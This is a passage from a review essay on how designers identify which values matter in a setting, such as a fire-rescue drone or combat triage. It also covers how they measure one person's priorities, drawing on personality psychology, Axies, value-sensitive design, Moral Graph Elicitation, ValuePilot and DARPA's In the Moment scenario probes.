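The situation affected which principles people favoured much more than personal values did. Strack and Gennerich report effect sizes as eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1, and the effect of the situation was .45. The effects of personal values were .06 (not statistically significant, p = .12) for the axis from self-enhancement to self-transcendence and .08 (borderline, p = .05) for the axis from openness to conservation. Strack and Gennerich nonetheless treat their hypothesis about personal values as confirmed.

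The gap is smaller than it looks, because this measure grows with the number of comparisons in a test. In this experiment, chance alone would produce an average of about .20 for the situation and .03 for each personal measure. The design also favoured the situation, because participants did not choose what they had supposedly done, and someone who has just "kept up a tradition" will naturally give reasons that suit traditions.

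Personal values had a clearer effect on how comfortable people were with the act itself. Participants agreed more with every justification when the action matched their own values (eta squared .28 for self-transcendence). If an agent asked for an explanation, a medic who treated A on her commander's orders could give a respectable reason, but it might reflect the order more than her own priorities.

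Strack and Gennerich also expected personal and situational values to amplify each other, so that people who valued universalism would be especially quick to use utilitarian arguments in a situation that called for them. They found no such interaction. If the same were true of triage, the setting would shift every medic in the same direction by the same amount, so an agent could take each medic's general profile and apply one correction for triage to all of them.

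The experiment's 132 people and seven abstract descriptions are not enough to rule out an interaction of moderate size. It also measured how people justify acts, and medics who give the same justification can still treat different casualties.

### Traits and single acts

Trait questionnaires might fill some of the gaps. The meta-analysis *Personality traits and personal values* found that the Big Five and Schwartz's values generally do not overlap much, so a trait score should give an agent information about the medic that her values do not.

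Since 1968, when Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, psychologists have argued about how well trait scores predict behavior. Mischel reviewed studies that used these scores to predict what people did in particular situations and found that the correlations rarely exceeded about .30, at which a trait accounts for 9% of the variance. He argued that people behave much less consistently across situations than trait theories assumed.

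Situations do not necessarily explain most of the differences in behaviour that personality traits leave unexplained, although some psychologists concluded that they must. In *Behavior as a Function of the Situation* (1983), David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments into correlations. These included Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience and research on whether bystanders help in an emergency. Although these experiments are known for showing the power of circumstances, the correlations between situation and behaviour were only around .4. Knowing that a medic is under orders, or that other people are standing by, would also leave most of the differences in behaviour unexplained.

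Seymour Epstein answered Mischel in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979). He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day's record usually predicted another day's poorly, but averages over many days agreed closely. Each act has accidental causes, such as a bad night's sleep or a rude patient, and these tend to cancel out when researchers average many acts. Epstein concluded that traits predict how someone behaves on average even when they predict single acts poorly.

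The arithmetic is simple. Let r₁ be the correlation between a trait and a single act, and let ρ be the typical correlation between one such act and another. The correlation between the trait and the average of n acts is then

rₙ = r₁ ÷ √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n].

The expression under the root is the variance of the average, which shrinks as chance influences on each occasion cancel out. Suppose that conscientiousness correlates .2 with whether a medic rechecks a tourniquet on one occasion, and that rechecking on one occasion correlates .1 with rechecking on another. These figures are invented but fall in the range that worried Mischel. The last column assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.

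| Occasions averaged | Correlation with the trait | Of 100 people above the median on the trait, number above the median on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | 56 |
| 5 | .38 | 62 |
| 10 | .46 | 65 |
| 50 | .58 | 70 |

A hospital choosing staff for a year of careful, repetitive work could use this questionnaire well, because it cares about average behavior and will employ many people. But an agent that has to predict whether one particular medic would recheck one particular tourniquet faces the case in the top row, where the questionnaire does only slightly better than a coin toss.

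An agent making fifty decisions for the medic does not belong in the bottom row, because it cannot work out from her average what she would do in each case. Suppose she treats the worst-off casualty in 60% of hard cases. An agent that also does so in 60% of cases, but picks them without knowing what makes her switch, would agree with her only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). In the other 48% of cases, its decision would differ from hers, even though their totals match.

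Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995) that much of a person's consistency lies in if-then patterns, in which someone reliably does one thing in one kind of situation and something else in another. Much of their evidence came from long observation of children at a summer camp. One child might become aggressive when other children teased him but stay calm when an adult told him off, while another might do the opposite. The two could have the same average level of aggression and so receive the same trait score.

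For our medic, the pattern might be that she treats the worst off if more supplies are on the way, and whoever has the best odds if they are not. This is similar to what Cohn and colleagues call invariance. An agent that knew the pattern could get the separate decisions right, but someone has to observe her repeatedly in each kind of situation to find it. That is possible at a camp where children quarrel every day, but a medic may meet a case like A and B only a few times in her career.

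### Risk-taking

In a rescue, the medic may also have to decide how much danger to accept. She could leave cover to reach A, or try a procedure that will either save him or kill him sooner. A general measure of her appetite for risk would be useful if she had the same attitude to both risks.

Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz (2002) found little sign of a general attitude to risk in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Attitude Scale*. They asked students how likely they were to do various risky things in five areas: finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The same person could be bold in one area and cautious in another. Much of the difference came from how dangerous and how rewarding people thought an activity was, rather than from their attitude to danger itself. A medic who climbs mountains at weekends may believe that climbing is safe, in which case her hobby wouldn't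 predict whether she would run across open ground under fire.

*Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017) is more favourable to general measures. Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. These were questionnaires about willingness to take risks, questions about how often people did risky things such as smoking, and tasks with real payoffs, such as choosing between lotteries. They found a general factor in the questionnaires that was related to risky activities in people's lives and was highly stable among 109 participants who repeated the measures six months later. They also found specific components, so a person can have an overall appetite for risk and still be unusually cautious about money.

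The behavioural tasks performed worse than the questionnaires, correlating only weakly with them and giving less stable results over time. This complicates the case for eliciting priorities from choices, because watching what someone does does not necessarily tell you more than asking what she is like. People asked how willing they are to take risks can think back over years of behaviour, which is a rough version of Epstein's averaging. A lottery task captures only a few minutes of behaviour, and the result may depend on how well the person understood the odds.

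The results show that a few choices, even real ones, can be a less reliable measure of a person than a good questionnaire. They don't show that the questionnaire would predict what the medic does under fire. Smoking and similar habits consist of many repeated acts, so general measures ought to predict them well. Laboratory lotteries also involve small sums of the participant's own money, whereas the medic may be taking risks with someone else's life.

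### Grave decisions, described and real

Advance directives are a closer parallel to the medic's problem. In these documents, people state what care they want if they later become unable to decide. Many directives contain a general instruction, such as not to prolong life when the burdens of treatment outweigh the benefits. *Relationship of General Advance Directive Instructions to Specific Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences in Patients with Serious Illness* (Schneiderman et al., 1992) compared such instructions with patients' wishes about particular procedures. The general instructions were a poor guide to the specific wishes.

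The wording makes this easy to understand. Two patients can both give the instruction to withhold treatment whose burdens outweigh its benefits, yet disagree about whether a month on a ventilator qualifies. The instruction leaves out the judgement the doctor most needs. A high universalism score likewise leaves out the judgement an agent most needs when choosing between A and B.

Asking about the specific treatment would solve that problem, but the patient would still be answering a question about an imagined future. Several experiments have tested whether people do what they say they would do in a moral dilemma. In the best known, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets told participants that five mice in a cage were about to receive a painful electric shock. Participants could press a button to send the shock to a cage with one mouse instead. They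 did not know that the shock was fake.

Of those who faced this choice, 16% refused to press the button. In a separate group that only read about the choice, 34% said they would refuse. Participants had also answered a set of standard dilemmas, many of them about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of what they felt and thought about the decision, such as how much it troubled them.

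These two gaps have different implications for an agent. The difference between 16% and 34% is between a real choice and a description of the same choice, so it shows how much description alone can distort the results. The standard dilemmas' failure to predict behaviour is harder to interpret, because they differed from the real choice in content as well as in being imaginary. Someone who refuses to push a man off a bridge may see nothing inconsistent in shocking one mouse to spare five. The dilemmas may therefore have failed partly for the same reason as general profiles, which is that answers about one kind of case do not carry over to another.

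Virtual reality lets researchers stage choices about human lives. In *Virtual Morality* (2016), Kathryn Francis and colleagues put people in a simulation of the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person off a bridge will save several others. Participants were more willing to push in the simulation than to endorse pushing when they read a description of the dilemma, and their hearts beat faster. As in the mouse experiment, people facing the choice were more willing to harm one to save several than written answers would suggest.

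That could matter for our medic, since a paper test might make her look more reluctant to sacrifice A to save more people than she would be in the field. But *Virtual Morality* compared judging an act with performing it. People can think an act is wrong and still do it, so the written answers may have accurately reported what participants believed. Participants also knew that nobody would die.

Most samples in this research consist of students and members of the public, and a medic's training might make her more consistent. *Virtual Morality in the Helping Professions* (Francis and colleagues, 2018) tested paramedics and fire service incident commanders. Their judgements and actions were much the same as those of untrained people, but they were less aroused during the simulation and regretted their actions less afterwards. Experience seems to have affected their emotional response more than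 their decisions. However, the simulated choice was whether to push someone off a bridge, which is not part of a paramedic's work. Training may have more influence on a choice between two casualties, which medics learn to make by rule.

The gap between described and real choices weakens one argument for replacing general questionnaires with scenarios. A scenario can describe the exact conflict the medic will face, which no general profile does, but her answer is still a statement about what she would do. Designers could correct for the gap if most people shift in the same direction when the choice becomes real. But if some people shift a lot and others not at all, scenarios could even rank the medics in the wrong order.

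### The case for general profiles

General profiles are best at predicting outcomes that build up from many acts. *The Power of Personality* (Roberts et al., 2007) reviewed long-term studies and found that traits predicted mortality, divorce and success at work about as well as social class or intelligence did. *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* (Soto, 2019) tried to replicate 78 published links. About 87% of the attempts succeeded, although the effects were typically somewhat weaker than in the original research. Few areas of psychology have replicated as well, and value priming has replicated much less well.

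Profiles are also fairly stable, so an agent would not need to question the medic again before every mission. Major life events seem to change people's values only slightly on average, though the size of the change varies widely between studies. However, Schwartz notes that people who live through hardship and upheaval tend to attach more importance to security and power than people in safety do. A profile the medic completed before a long deployment could therefore be out of date by the end, and it would make sense to repeat the questionnaire then.

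The short version of the questionnaire has only 21 items, whereas covering ten kinds of scenario would require 300 to 500 forced choices from every medic, based on Cohn and colleagues' estimate of the number needed for each scenario. Much of that effort would be unnecessary for medics whose strong general values already settle most of the conflicts, and designers can use the work on value importance to get a rough idea of who those medics are.

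No set of scenarios will cover everything that happens in a disaster. A casualty may be the person who planted the bomb, or the only interpreter may have wounds that can wait. An agent that had learnt only the medic's answers to questions about odds of survival would have nothing relevant to draw on in these cases. Her general values would let it guess somewhat better than chance, and it could treat the guess as a reason to ask her when there is time. If there isn't, a weak prediction may still be better than the designers' default.

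## Finding out which values matter in a setting

To write a question about casualties A and B, designers must first decide which values it will test. Cohn and colleagues tested for saving the most lives and for a survivor's quality of life, so their results could not show that a medic also cares about keeping a promise to a casualty. Designers therefore have to identify the relevant values before they estimate how a particular person ranks them, as Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues propose in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023). Mistakes in choosing the values are hard to correct later because people can't rank a value that isn't on the list.

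A drone is searching a burning block of flats and has enough battery left for one more task. It can search the third floor, where a neighbour thinks an elderly man may be asleep, or stay with two firefighters on the second floor and warn them if the stairs behind them fill with smoke. Either way, its camera films the inside of people's homes, and the incident commander is too busy to watch the video. Which values should the drone's designers ask the commander to rank?

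### Axies

*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) starts from a large collection of opinions on a concrete question. The opinions came from two Dutch consultations in spring 2020, one on lifting Covid-19 restrictions and the other on one municipality's energy policy. Residents chose from a set of policies, within the limits the government faced, and could explain their choices. One person who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote that loneliness killed more people than the virus did. This gave the researchers 59,461 comments on Covid and 3,221 on energy.

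Nobody can read 59,461 comments closely, so software chooses which ones each reader sees. The procedure has four steps:

1. Three people read separately. After each comment, a reader can add a value to her own list, with a name and some keywords, or revise one that is already there. The comment doesn't have to name the value.
2. A language model converts every comment and every listed value into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each unread comment, the software finds the distance to the nearest comment that anyone in the group has seen, or to the nearest value on that reader's list. It then shows her the comment for which this distance is greatest.
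3. She stops when several new comments in a row have changed nothing on her list. On average this took a little over an hour and produced 11 to 13 values.
4. The three readers merge their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first, and they combine the pair, reword it or leave it alone. At the end they write down the goal that someone who holds each value would have in this setting. This took about two hours.

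The second step prioritises unusual comments. If 500 residents write that the drone should find people quickly, the software will show a reader a few of those comments and then one from a deaf tenant who couldn't hear loudspeaker instructions. This seems useful when missing a rare concern could lead to a death. However, Liscio and colleagues did not compare the method with reading comments in random order, so it is unclear how much the software helps.

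Two groups of three researchers each listed values for both topics. Their lists had 11 and 9 values for Covid and 14 and 13 for energy, including "nuclear family", "acceptance of misbehavior", "landscape preservation" and "planning for rainy days". To judge how specific the values were to each topic, two graduate students with a background in policy rated them without knowing which list each came from. They rated from 1 to 5 whether knowing citizens' preferences about a value would help someone making Covid policy, and whether it would help someone making energy policy. Values scored much higher on their own topic. For the Covid values, the chance that a random Covid rating was higher than a random energy rating was 88 percentage points greater than the chance that it was lower.

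Another 52 people, recruited online, rated how clear the values were. The averages were 4.41 out of 5 for the Covid values and 4.11 for the energy values, and only "distrust" scored below 3.

Liscio et al. (2022) extended the evaluation from 60 to 80 people and added Schwartz's ten values for comparison. The students rated the Axies values as more useful for their own topic than Schwartz's. The online participants found Schwartz's values about as clear as the Covid values and clearer than the energy values. But when labelling the values behind comments, they used the Axies values more often and agreed more about which ones applied, although agreement was low for every list.

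These results show that the values fit their topics, but the lists may still leave out important ones. The check for consistency between the two groups' lists was also lenient, requiring only that each value share at least one labelled comment with some value on the other group's list. The same two students rated specificity in both papers, and the number of values they scored below 3 on the values' own topic rose from two to four. All six readers were highly educated, aged between 20 and 35 and living in the Netherlands. Neither study gave the lists to an agent or tested whether they predict anyone's behaviour.

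To use Axies for the drone, a fire service could ask residents what the drone should do in a burning building, and why. The resulting list of values might include quick rescue, privacy at home and equal cover for poorer districts. Residents would probably say little about the two firefighters, because few of them know what it is like to have a fire cut off their way out. Using debriefing reports from fire crews would produce a different list.

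### Value-sensitive design and the fire service

Designers can also find the values by talking to the people who will use the drone. This is central to value-sensitive design, a set of methods that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. Designers move between conceptual work on what the values mean, empirical work with the people affected, and technical work on how the design supports or obstructs those values. They consider both direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. In the burning building, the commander is a direct stakeholder and the sleeping man is an indirect one.

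In *Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services* (2024), Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx applied this approach in three focus groups with 11 people. The first group had three incident commanders who worked on innovation projects. The other two together had three firefighters, two dispatchers, two commanders and a personnel specialist. Participants listed everyone an AI system might affect, chose the most important groups, and wrote down the good and bad effects they expected for each.

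After the first session, the researchers added two scenarios and a short introduction to AI. In one, firefighters at a burning storage tank wear sensors, and an AI system warns the commander if a firefighter is under stress or too close to danger. In the other, a tanker carrying hazardous material hits a tree, and the system recommends which resources the dispatcher should send.

The researchers grouped the answers into 13 themes. Seven were values from Friedman's list: autonomy, identity, informed consent, privacy, physical well-being, psychological well-being and trust. The other six, such as accountability, reliability and transparency, concerned the AI itself. Participants expected AI to affect all seven values for firefighters. They named only autonomy, identity and physical well-being for commanders, and privacy, trust and both kinds of well-being for citizens.

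Body sensors could both help and harm firefighters. Participants thought the sensors could protect firefighters by giving the commander a better view of who was in danger. But they also said firefighters tend to resist such monitoring and worry that someone will use the data to show they performed badly. One suggestion was a personal data safe that a commander could open only when lives were at risk.

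These were the participants' expectations about each group. Mioch and colleagues did not ask the groups to rank the values, and no citizens took part, so the citizens' concerns are the fire service's guesses. The scenarios may also have influenced the answers. Each had a second version in which the researchers gave the AI more autonomy to bring out ethical problems, and participants named only drawbacks for human autonomy. Participants may really have had this worry, but reading about software taking over a dispatcher's decisions also encourages it.

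Nobody in the groups raised fairness or discrimination, but fairness could still matter for the drone, which might recognise adults through smoke better than it recognises small children. A crew imagining the system would have little reason to think of this, though an engineer who had tested the camera might. Mioch and colleagues recommend supplementing what participants say with published AI principles, which include fairness.

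Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues held workshops with rescue workers about robots, which are closer to our example (*Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, 2017). According to Mioch and colleagues, the values identified in these workshops included personal safety, the safety of others, effectiveness, ease of use and authority for firefighters, but not autonomy or identity. Mioch and colleagues suggest that software advising on decisions may threaten these last two values more than a robot does, because judging the situation is central to a firefighter's work.

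The difference may also come from the vocabulary. Friedman's list has no entry for effectiveness, so Mioch and colleagues recorded better performance under physical well-being. They also listed physical well-being for every stakeholder group, so that value would not help the drone choose between the third floor and the crew. Harbers and colleagues' distinction between personal safety and the safety of others fits the commander's problem better.

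Asking responders what they want from a drone doesn't establish their priorities. At a workshop described in *Emergency response providers rate benefits of using drones in disaster management missions*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, responders wanted live data on both potential victims and crews. That request doesn't show which they would give up if the drone could follow only one.

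*The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships* (2020) describes using scenarios to design an emergency drone with its future users. This can bring out conflicts between values, and the paper's examples are the drone's autonomy against human control and its capabilities against safety. Trying a working system can reveal more. In *Firefighters’ Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024), which draws on interviews from two field trials, firefighters found visual signals adequate but had trouble with information overload from audio. People may not think about keeping the radio channel clear until a drone's audio interferes with it.

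### Interviews by a language model

Focus groups take two hours and reach few people. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a language model interview people instead. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, used GPT-4, which newer models have surpassed, so the study's results are better evidence about the procedure than about how well current models could interview people.

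In this approach, values are criteria that people use in making choices and that are "not merely instrumental". If you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, wanting a place quiet enough for an intimate conversation reflects what you care about, while needing one that is open is only a practical requirement. The interviewer therefore asks what people pay attention to when they choose.

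Suppose a firefighter says the drone should stay with the crew because "we never leave our own". That is a slogan, so the model prompts her to describe a time when she acted on it. She remembers a fire where she listened over the radio for changes in a colleague's breathing and kept checking whether he still knew the way out. The model turns what she noticed into a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, such as "signs that a colleague has lost his bearings". She can edit the card until she is satisfied.

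The method then compares values using short stories that GPT-4 writes about fictional people who move from one participant's value to another's. Participants say whether each person became wiser. In our example, a story might describe a firefighter who used to search as many rooms as possible but now checks the crew's way out first. If most participants agree that she became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. Together, the arrows form the moral graph.

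Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants discussed how a chatbot should answer one of three questions, about abortion, a disobedient child, or the weapons used in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Each participant typically took 15 minutes, and the resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly in the graph.

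Those figures measure satisfaction, and people who can edit their own card have good reason to be satisfied with it. The comparisons are more doubtful because the researchers had GPT-4 write each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which makes the question leading. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. This could be checked by showing half the participants a story with the same two values in the opposite order. If most of them still agreed that the character had become wiser, the arrow between the values would reflect how the story was written.

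The researchers also tested whether the cards apply beyond the question that produced them. Participants judged a card wise for their chosen question 38.2% of the time if it came from that question, and 38.3% if it came from another. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. But the software had selected cards that resembled the participant's own value, whichever question they came from, and all three questions were about how a chatbot should reply to someone. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a card from a house fire would apply at a chemical plant.

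Some human values may also not apply to a machine. A firefighter might describe the courage to enter a room when she is afraid, but a drone risks only its own hardware. Klingefjord and colleagues raise the same concern about AI in therapy, where a machine's best role may differ from a human therapist's.

### Automatic labelling

Designers can also have a model label the values in a situation without interviewing anyone. *ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began with six values (curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness). GPT-4 wrote domestic scenarios involving these values, proposed ten actions for each scenario, and scored every action from −1 (strongly contradicts a value) to +1 (strongly supports it). In a separate session, GPT-4 labelled the scenarios again without seeing the intended values, and the researchers discarded any whose labels didn't match. Four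 people reviewed the rest, leaving 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions.

The researchers trained a smaller model on this material to score new scenarios. Its scores were within 0.2 of the correct label 66.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the best of four general language models. The smaller model had an advantage because its training labels came from the same source as the test labels. GPT-4 produced the labels and people reviewed them, so the test measures how well the model learnt that way of scoring, not whether the people in a scenario would recognise the values as theirs.

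Luo and colleagues then asked 40 people to rate how much the six values mattered in their daily lives and to rank possible actions in 11 domestic scenarios. Their system combined the ratings with its own scores to predict each person's ranking. Its rankings were 73.2% similar to people's own, compared with 69.2% for GPT-5, although even a random order would score above 50% on this measure. It predicted people's first choice 46% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-5. The system's accuracy on first choices fell to 32% without the personal ratings, but only to 44% without the adjustment for the scenario.

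In these scenarios, knowing the person's general priorities helped much more than adjusting for the situation. This is some evidence for general profiles, but participants had been told to let their stated values guide their rankings, which would make their values and rankings agree more closely. The scenarios also involved household choices, which are a weak guide to what someone would do in a fire.

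If designers applied the six values to the drone, searching the third floor and staying with the crew would probably both score high on security. The list does not include privacy or the commander's control. Designers can add values to ValuePilot, but they need another method to find out which ones to add.

More recent research often focuses on what happens after someone has listed the values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes combining different people's rankings as a third step, after identification and estimation. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) addresses this step by looking for agreements within groups of people whose values differ. In one case study, it takes each person's values from earlier research. Better ways of combining rankings cannot restore a value that the original list left out.

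### Comparing the lists for the drone

Nobody has tried all four methods on the same problem. The table gives a guess at what each method would find for the drone, based on where the method gets its information.

| Method | Values it might list | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Axies, using residents' comments | Quick rescue, privacy at home, equal cover for all districts | The crew's way out |
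| Fire-service focus groups | Physical well-being, control over decisions, privacy of crew data, accountability | Fairness between residents |
| Interviews by a language model with firefighters | Keeping a way out open, not giving up on a room too soon | Values that suit a drone but not a person |
| ValuePilot with its original six values | Security, fairness, perhaps curiosity | Privacy, human control, whose security is at stake |

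Much of the difference comes from who supplies the information. None of these methods includes the sleeping man as a participant, although the choice may decide whether he lives. Liscio and colleagues accept that Axies involves the public only passively, since a few experts interpret what people have written. They also point out that value-sensitive design usually reaches few people. A fire service could combine the two by running focus groups first with crews and then with residents, including some who have escaped from a fire. It could then search public comments for concerns that both groups missed.

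Adding more people does not ensure that those with relevant experience have much influence. Klingefjord and colleagues found a ranking method that may help. In the abortion discussions, they identified 60 conversations with people who had had an abortion or considered one. These people most often expressed the value "informed autonomy". As more participants took part, that value rose to the top when the researchers ranked values with PageRank, which gives more credit for beating a value that has itself beaten others. It slipped slightly when they counted votes instead. This is one value on one question, but it suggests that a few survivors of fires could influence a list written mostly by people who have never been in a fire.

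None of the methods can cover every situation. The drone might find a man who is awake and refuses to leave without his neighbour, or someone who is still setting fires. Mioch and colleagues used scenarios set a few years ahead, which helps with technology that people can already imagine. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their graph may do poorly in situations very different from any that humans have faced. Liscio and colleagues argue that designers should update lists of values over time, partly because some values only emerge in concrete situations. The fire service could review every case in which a commander overrode the drone and check whether she was acting on a value missing from the list.

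### How narrowly to define a setting

All these methods require someone to decide what counts as the setting. The drone's designers could ask about emergencies in general, fires in blocks of flats, or fires at night with a crew inside and a resident unaccounted for. If the setting is too broad, the list will contain words such as "safety", which are little more specific than Schwartz's values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, warns that such general language leaves developers to interpret the values themselves and may produce inconsistent systems.

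Defining settings too narrowly soon makes the work impractical. Five yes-or-no details, such as whether it is night or whether children live there, make 32 settings (2⁵). An Axies list took three people about nine hours combined, so 32 lists would take around 288 hours. Dividing the 3,221 energy comments equally among the settings would leave about 100 for each.

The Axies evaluation suggests another drawback, that a narrow topic may need its own list of values but also make that list harder for outsiders to understand. The policy students found Schwartz's values less useful for energy than for Covid, which Liscio et al. attribute to energy being the narrower topic. Online participants also found the specific energy values less clear than the Covid ones. With only two topics, though, these differences could simply be due to everyone living through the pandemic.

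The values that matter in a setting depend on who is involved as well as what is happening. Liscio et al. treat healthcare workers in the pandemic as a separate context from ordinary residents, because a list drawn from residents may not capture the workers' values. By that reasoning, the crew and the tenants in the burning building need separate lists.

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model writes the contexts as short phrases, such as "When advising someone in distress". Several can apply at once. For the drone, "when someone may be trapped" and "when a crew may lose its way out" would both fit. The graph could show the wisest value for each context, but the commander would still have to decide which context took priority.

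Liscio et al. propose comparing Axies lists from two contexts to see how the contexts differ. Designers could use the same comparison to decide whether to split a setting in two. For example, they could make separate lists for fires in flats and fires in factories, and keep them separate only if the values or their meanings differed. But the two groups of readers in the Axies study produced somewhat different lists even for the same topic. Designers would therefore need at least two groups for each kind of fire, and should split the setting only if the lists for different kinds of fire differ more than the lists for the same kind.

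## Measuring one person's priorities with scenarios

DARPA's In the Moment programme uses scenario probes to find out how one commander or medic ranks the relevant values, since a list of those values doesn't show their ranking. Each probe is a short description of a situation with a forced choice. It targets one decision-maker attribute, such as how far a medic favours saving the most lives, and a person's answers to a set of probes make up their profile. DARPA (2022) originally planned to compare algorithms with a group of experts, but Cohn and colleagues built a separate profile for each person.

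### Six attributes in combat triage

Cohn and colleagues' main studies measured two attributes: saving the most lives and quality of life. McVay, de Visser and colleagues define four more in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides on the programme's results.

| Attribute | What it measures | Example of a high-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the most lives | How far a medic puts the number of survivors before the needs of the most critical casualty | Treating several moderately injured people instead of one who is severely wounded |
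| Quality of life | How much weight she gives to how well a survivor will function afterwards | Treating the casualty who is likely to walk again |
| Merit | How far a casualty's moral responsibility for the situation affects his priority | Treating a bystander before the man who started the fight |
| Affiliation | How far she favours casualties connected to her own military unit | Treating a comrade before a stranger |
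| Personal safety | How far she puts her own safety first when she faces danger | Staying in cover while a casualty calls for help |
| Search or stay | How far she puts looking for more casualties before treating the ones she has found | Leaving a casualty half treated to check the next building |

A low score often reflects a priority too. A medic who scores low on saving the most lives tends to treat the most critical casualty, even if fewer people survive.

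None of the six is on Schwartz's list, but some are close to values that are. Personal safety is a narrow form of security, and affiliation captures the conflict between benevolence towards one's own people and universalism. "Search or stay" is harder to place. A medic may leave a casualty because she cares about people nobody has found yet, or because she estimates that there are many of them, and only the first reason is a priority.

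Researchers have changed the list of attributes several times. Phillips, Tanaka and Woods developed an early version with a former NATO Force Surgeon (*An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*). Its five attributes included mission success and willingness to withhold care. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) used six, based on earlier research and interviews with triage experts (*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*). One was continuing care, a tendency to stay with current patients instead of switching to new ones. Such changes are normal in exploratory research, but evidence that probes work for one attribute is weak evidence that they work for others.

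### How a probe isolates one priority

The original choice between A and B tests whether the medic prioritises saving the most lives, because the two men differ only in their odds. If A also belonged to her unit, choosing him could mean that she favours either the worst off or her own side. To test affiliation alone, researchers would give both casualties the same wounds and odds, and vary only their unit.

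That version would show whom she favors when nothing else is at stake. To measure how strongly, researchers could make the stranger's wounds gradually worse and see when she switches to treating the stranger. She might use affiliation only as a tie-breaker and switch as soon as the stranger is slightly worse off, or she might never switch, even if the stranger would die while she treated a comrade's broken arm.

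Isolating a priority is harder in a realistic story. Cognitive scientists wrote the 62 scenarios in Hu and colleagues' dataset. Each scenario's writer labelled the answers as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. In one scenario, an ambulance worker with room for one patient has just loaded a wounded man when she learns that he is an armed robber. The shop clerk he shot is inside, in equally serious condition. Keeping the robber in the ambulance counts as high on continuing care, and unloading him counts as low. But someone who thinks the victim deserves help first would also unload the robber, so that choice may reflect a view about merit more than a low priority on continuing care.

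A scenario on risk aversion has a different problem. A medic with an inexperienced assistant faces six casualties. The two can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival, or treat three each, giving the medic's three a high chance and the assistant's three a low one. Hu and colleagues label the second plan risk-averse. If "moderate" means 50%, "high" 90% and "low" 10%, both plans save three people on average, but the number of survivors varies less under the second, so the label is defensible. But a medic might well choose the first plan because it leaves nobody with a low chance, and she would then count as willing to take risks when she was trying to be fair.

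Longer scenarios leave more room for ambiguity about which value a choice reflects. In Phillips and colleagues' pilot, an explosion hits a convoy that must get an intelligence officer back to base. He has an eye injury, while the other five casualties have burns, shrapnel wounds or a partly severed leg. A medic who treats him first is clearly not going by medical need, but the choice could raise her score for mission success or for valuing some lives above others.

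Real decisions often involve several attributes at once, so an agent also has to know which ones matter in a given case. The programme's second phase is about cybersecurity. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, by Kitware, a software company that works on the programme, describes algorithms that predict how relevant each attribute is and then weigh the attributes against each other.

### From answers to a distribution

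Each answer to a probe receives a score on the attribute. Suppose the scores for saving the most lives run from 0, for always favouring the most critical casualty, to 1, for always favouring the greatest number of survivors. The medic answers six probes and scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Her average of 0.7 does not show that one answer was nearly the opposite of her usual choice.

Cohn and colleagues keep this information by using kernel density estimation, a standard method for turning a limited set of observations into a smooth curve. The method places a small bump on each score and averages the bumps:

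f(x) = (1 ÷ nh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) ÷ h)

n is the number of answers, xᵢ is the score of each answer, K is the shape of the bump (often a bell curve) and h is its width. For the medic, the curve has a tall hump around 0.8 and a low one near 0.1. Very narrow bumps turn every answer into a separate spike, while very wide ones hide the exception near 0.1. With only six answers, the choice of width can affect the profile as much as the answers do. Cohn and colleagues do not report the width they used.

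They build the same kind of curve from an agent's answers and compare the two with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. When there are only a few possible choices, the formula is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the time that the person and the agent make choice i, and mᵢ is the average of the two shares. For smooth curves, an integral replaces the sum. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they do not overlap at all.

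Suppose the medic favours the greatest number of survivors in 80% of cases and the most critical casualty in 20%, while the agent splits its choices 50/50. The averages are 0.65 and 0.35. The calculation is then:

- For the medic, 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 0.078.
- For the agent, 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 0.068.
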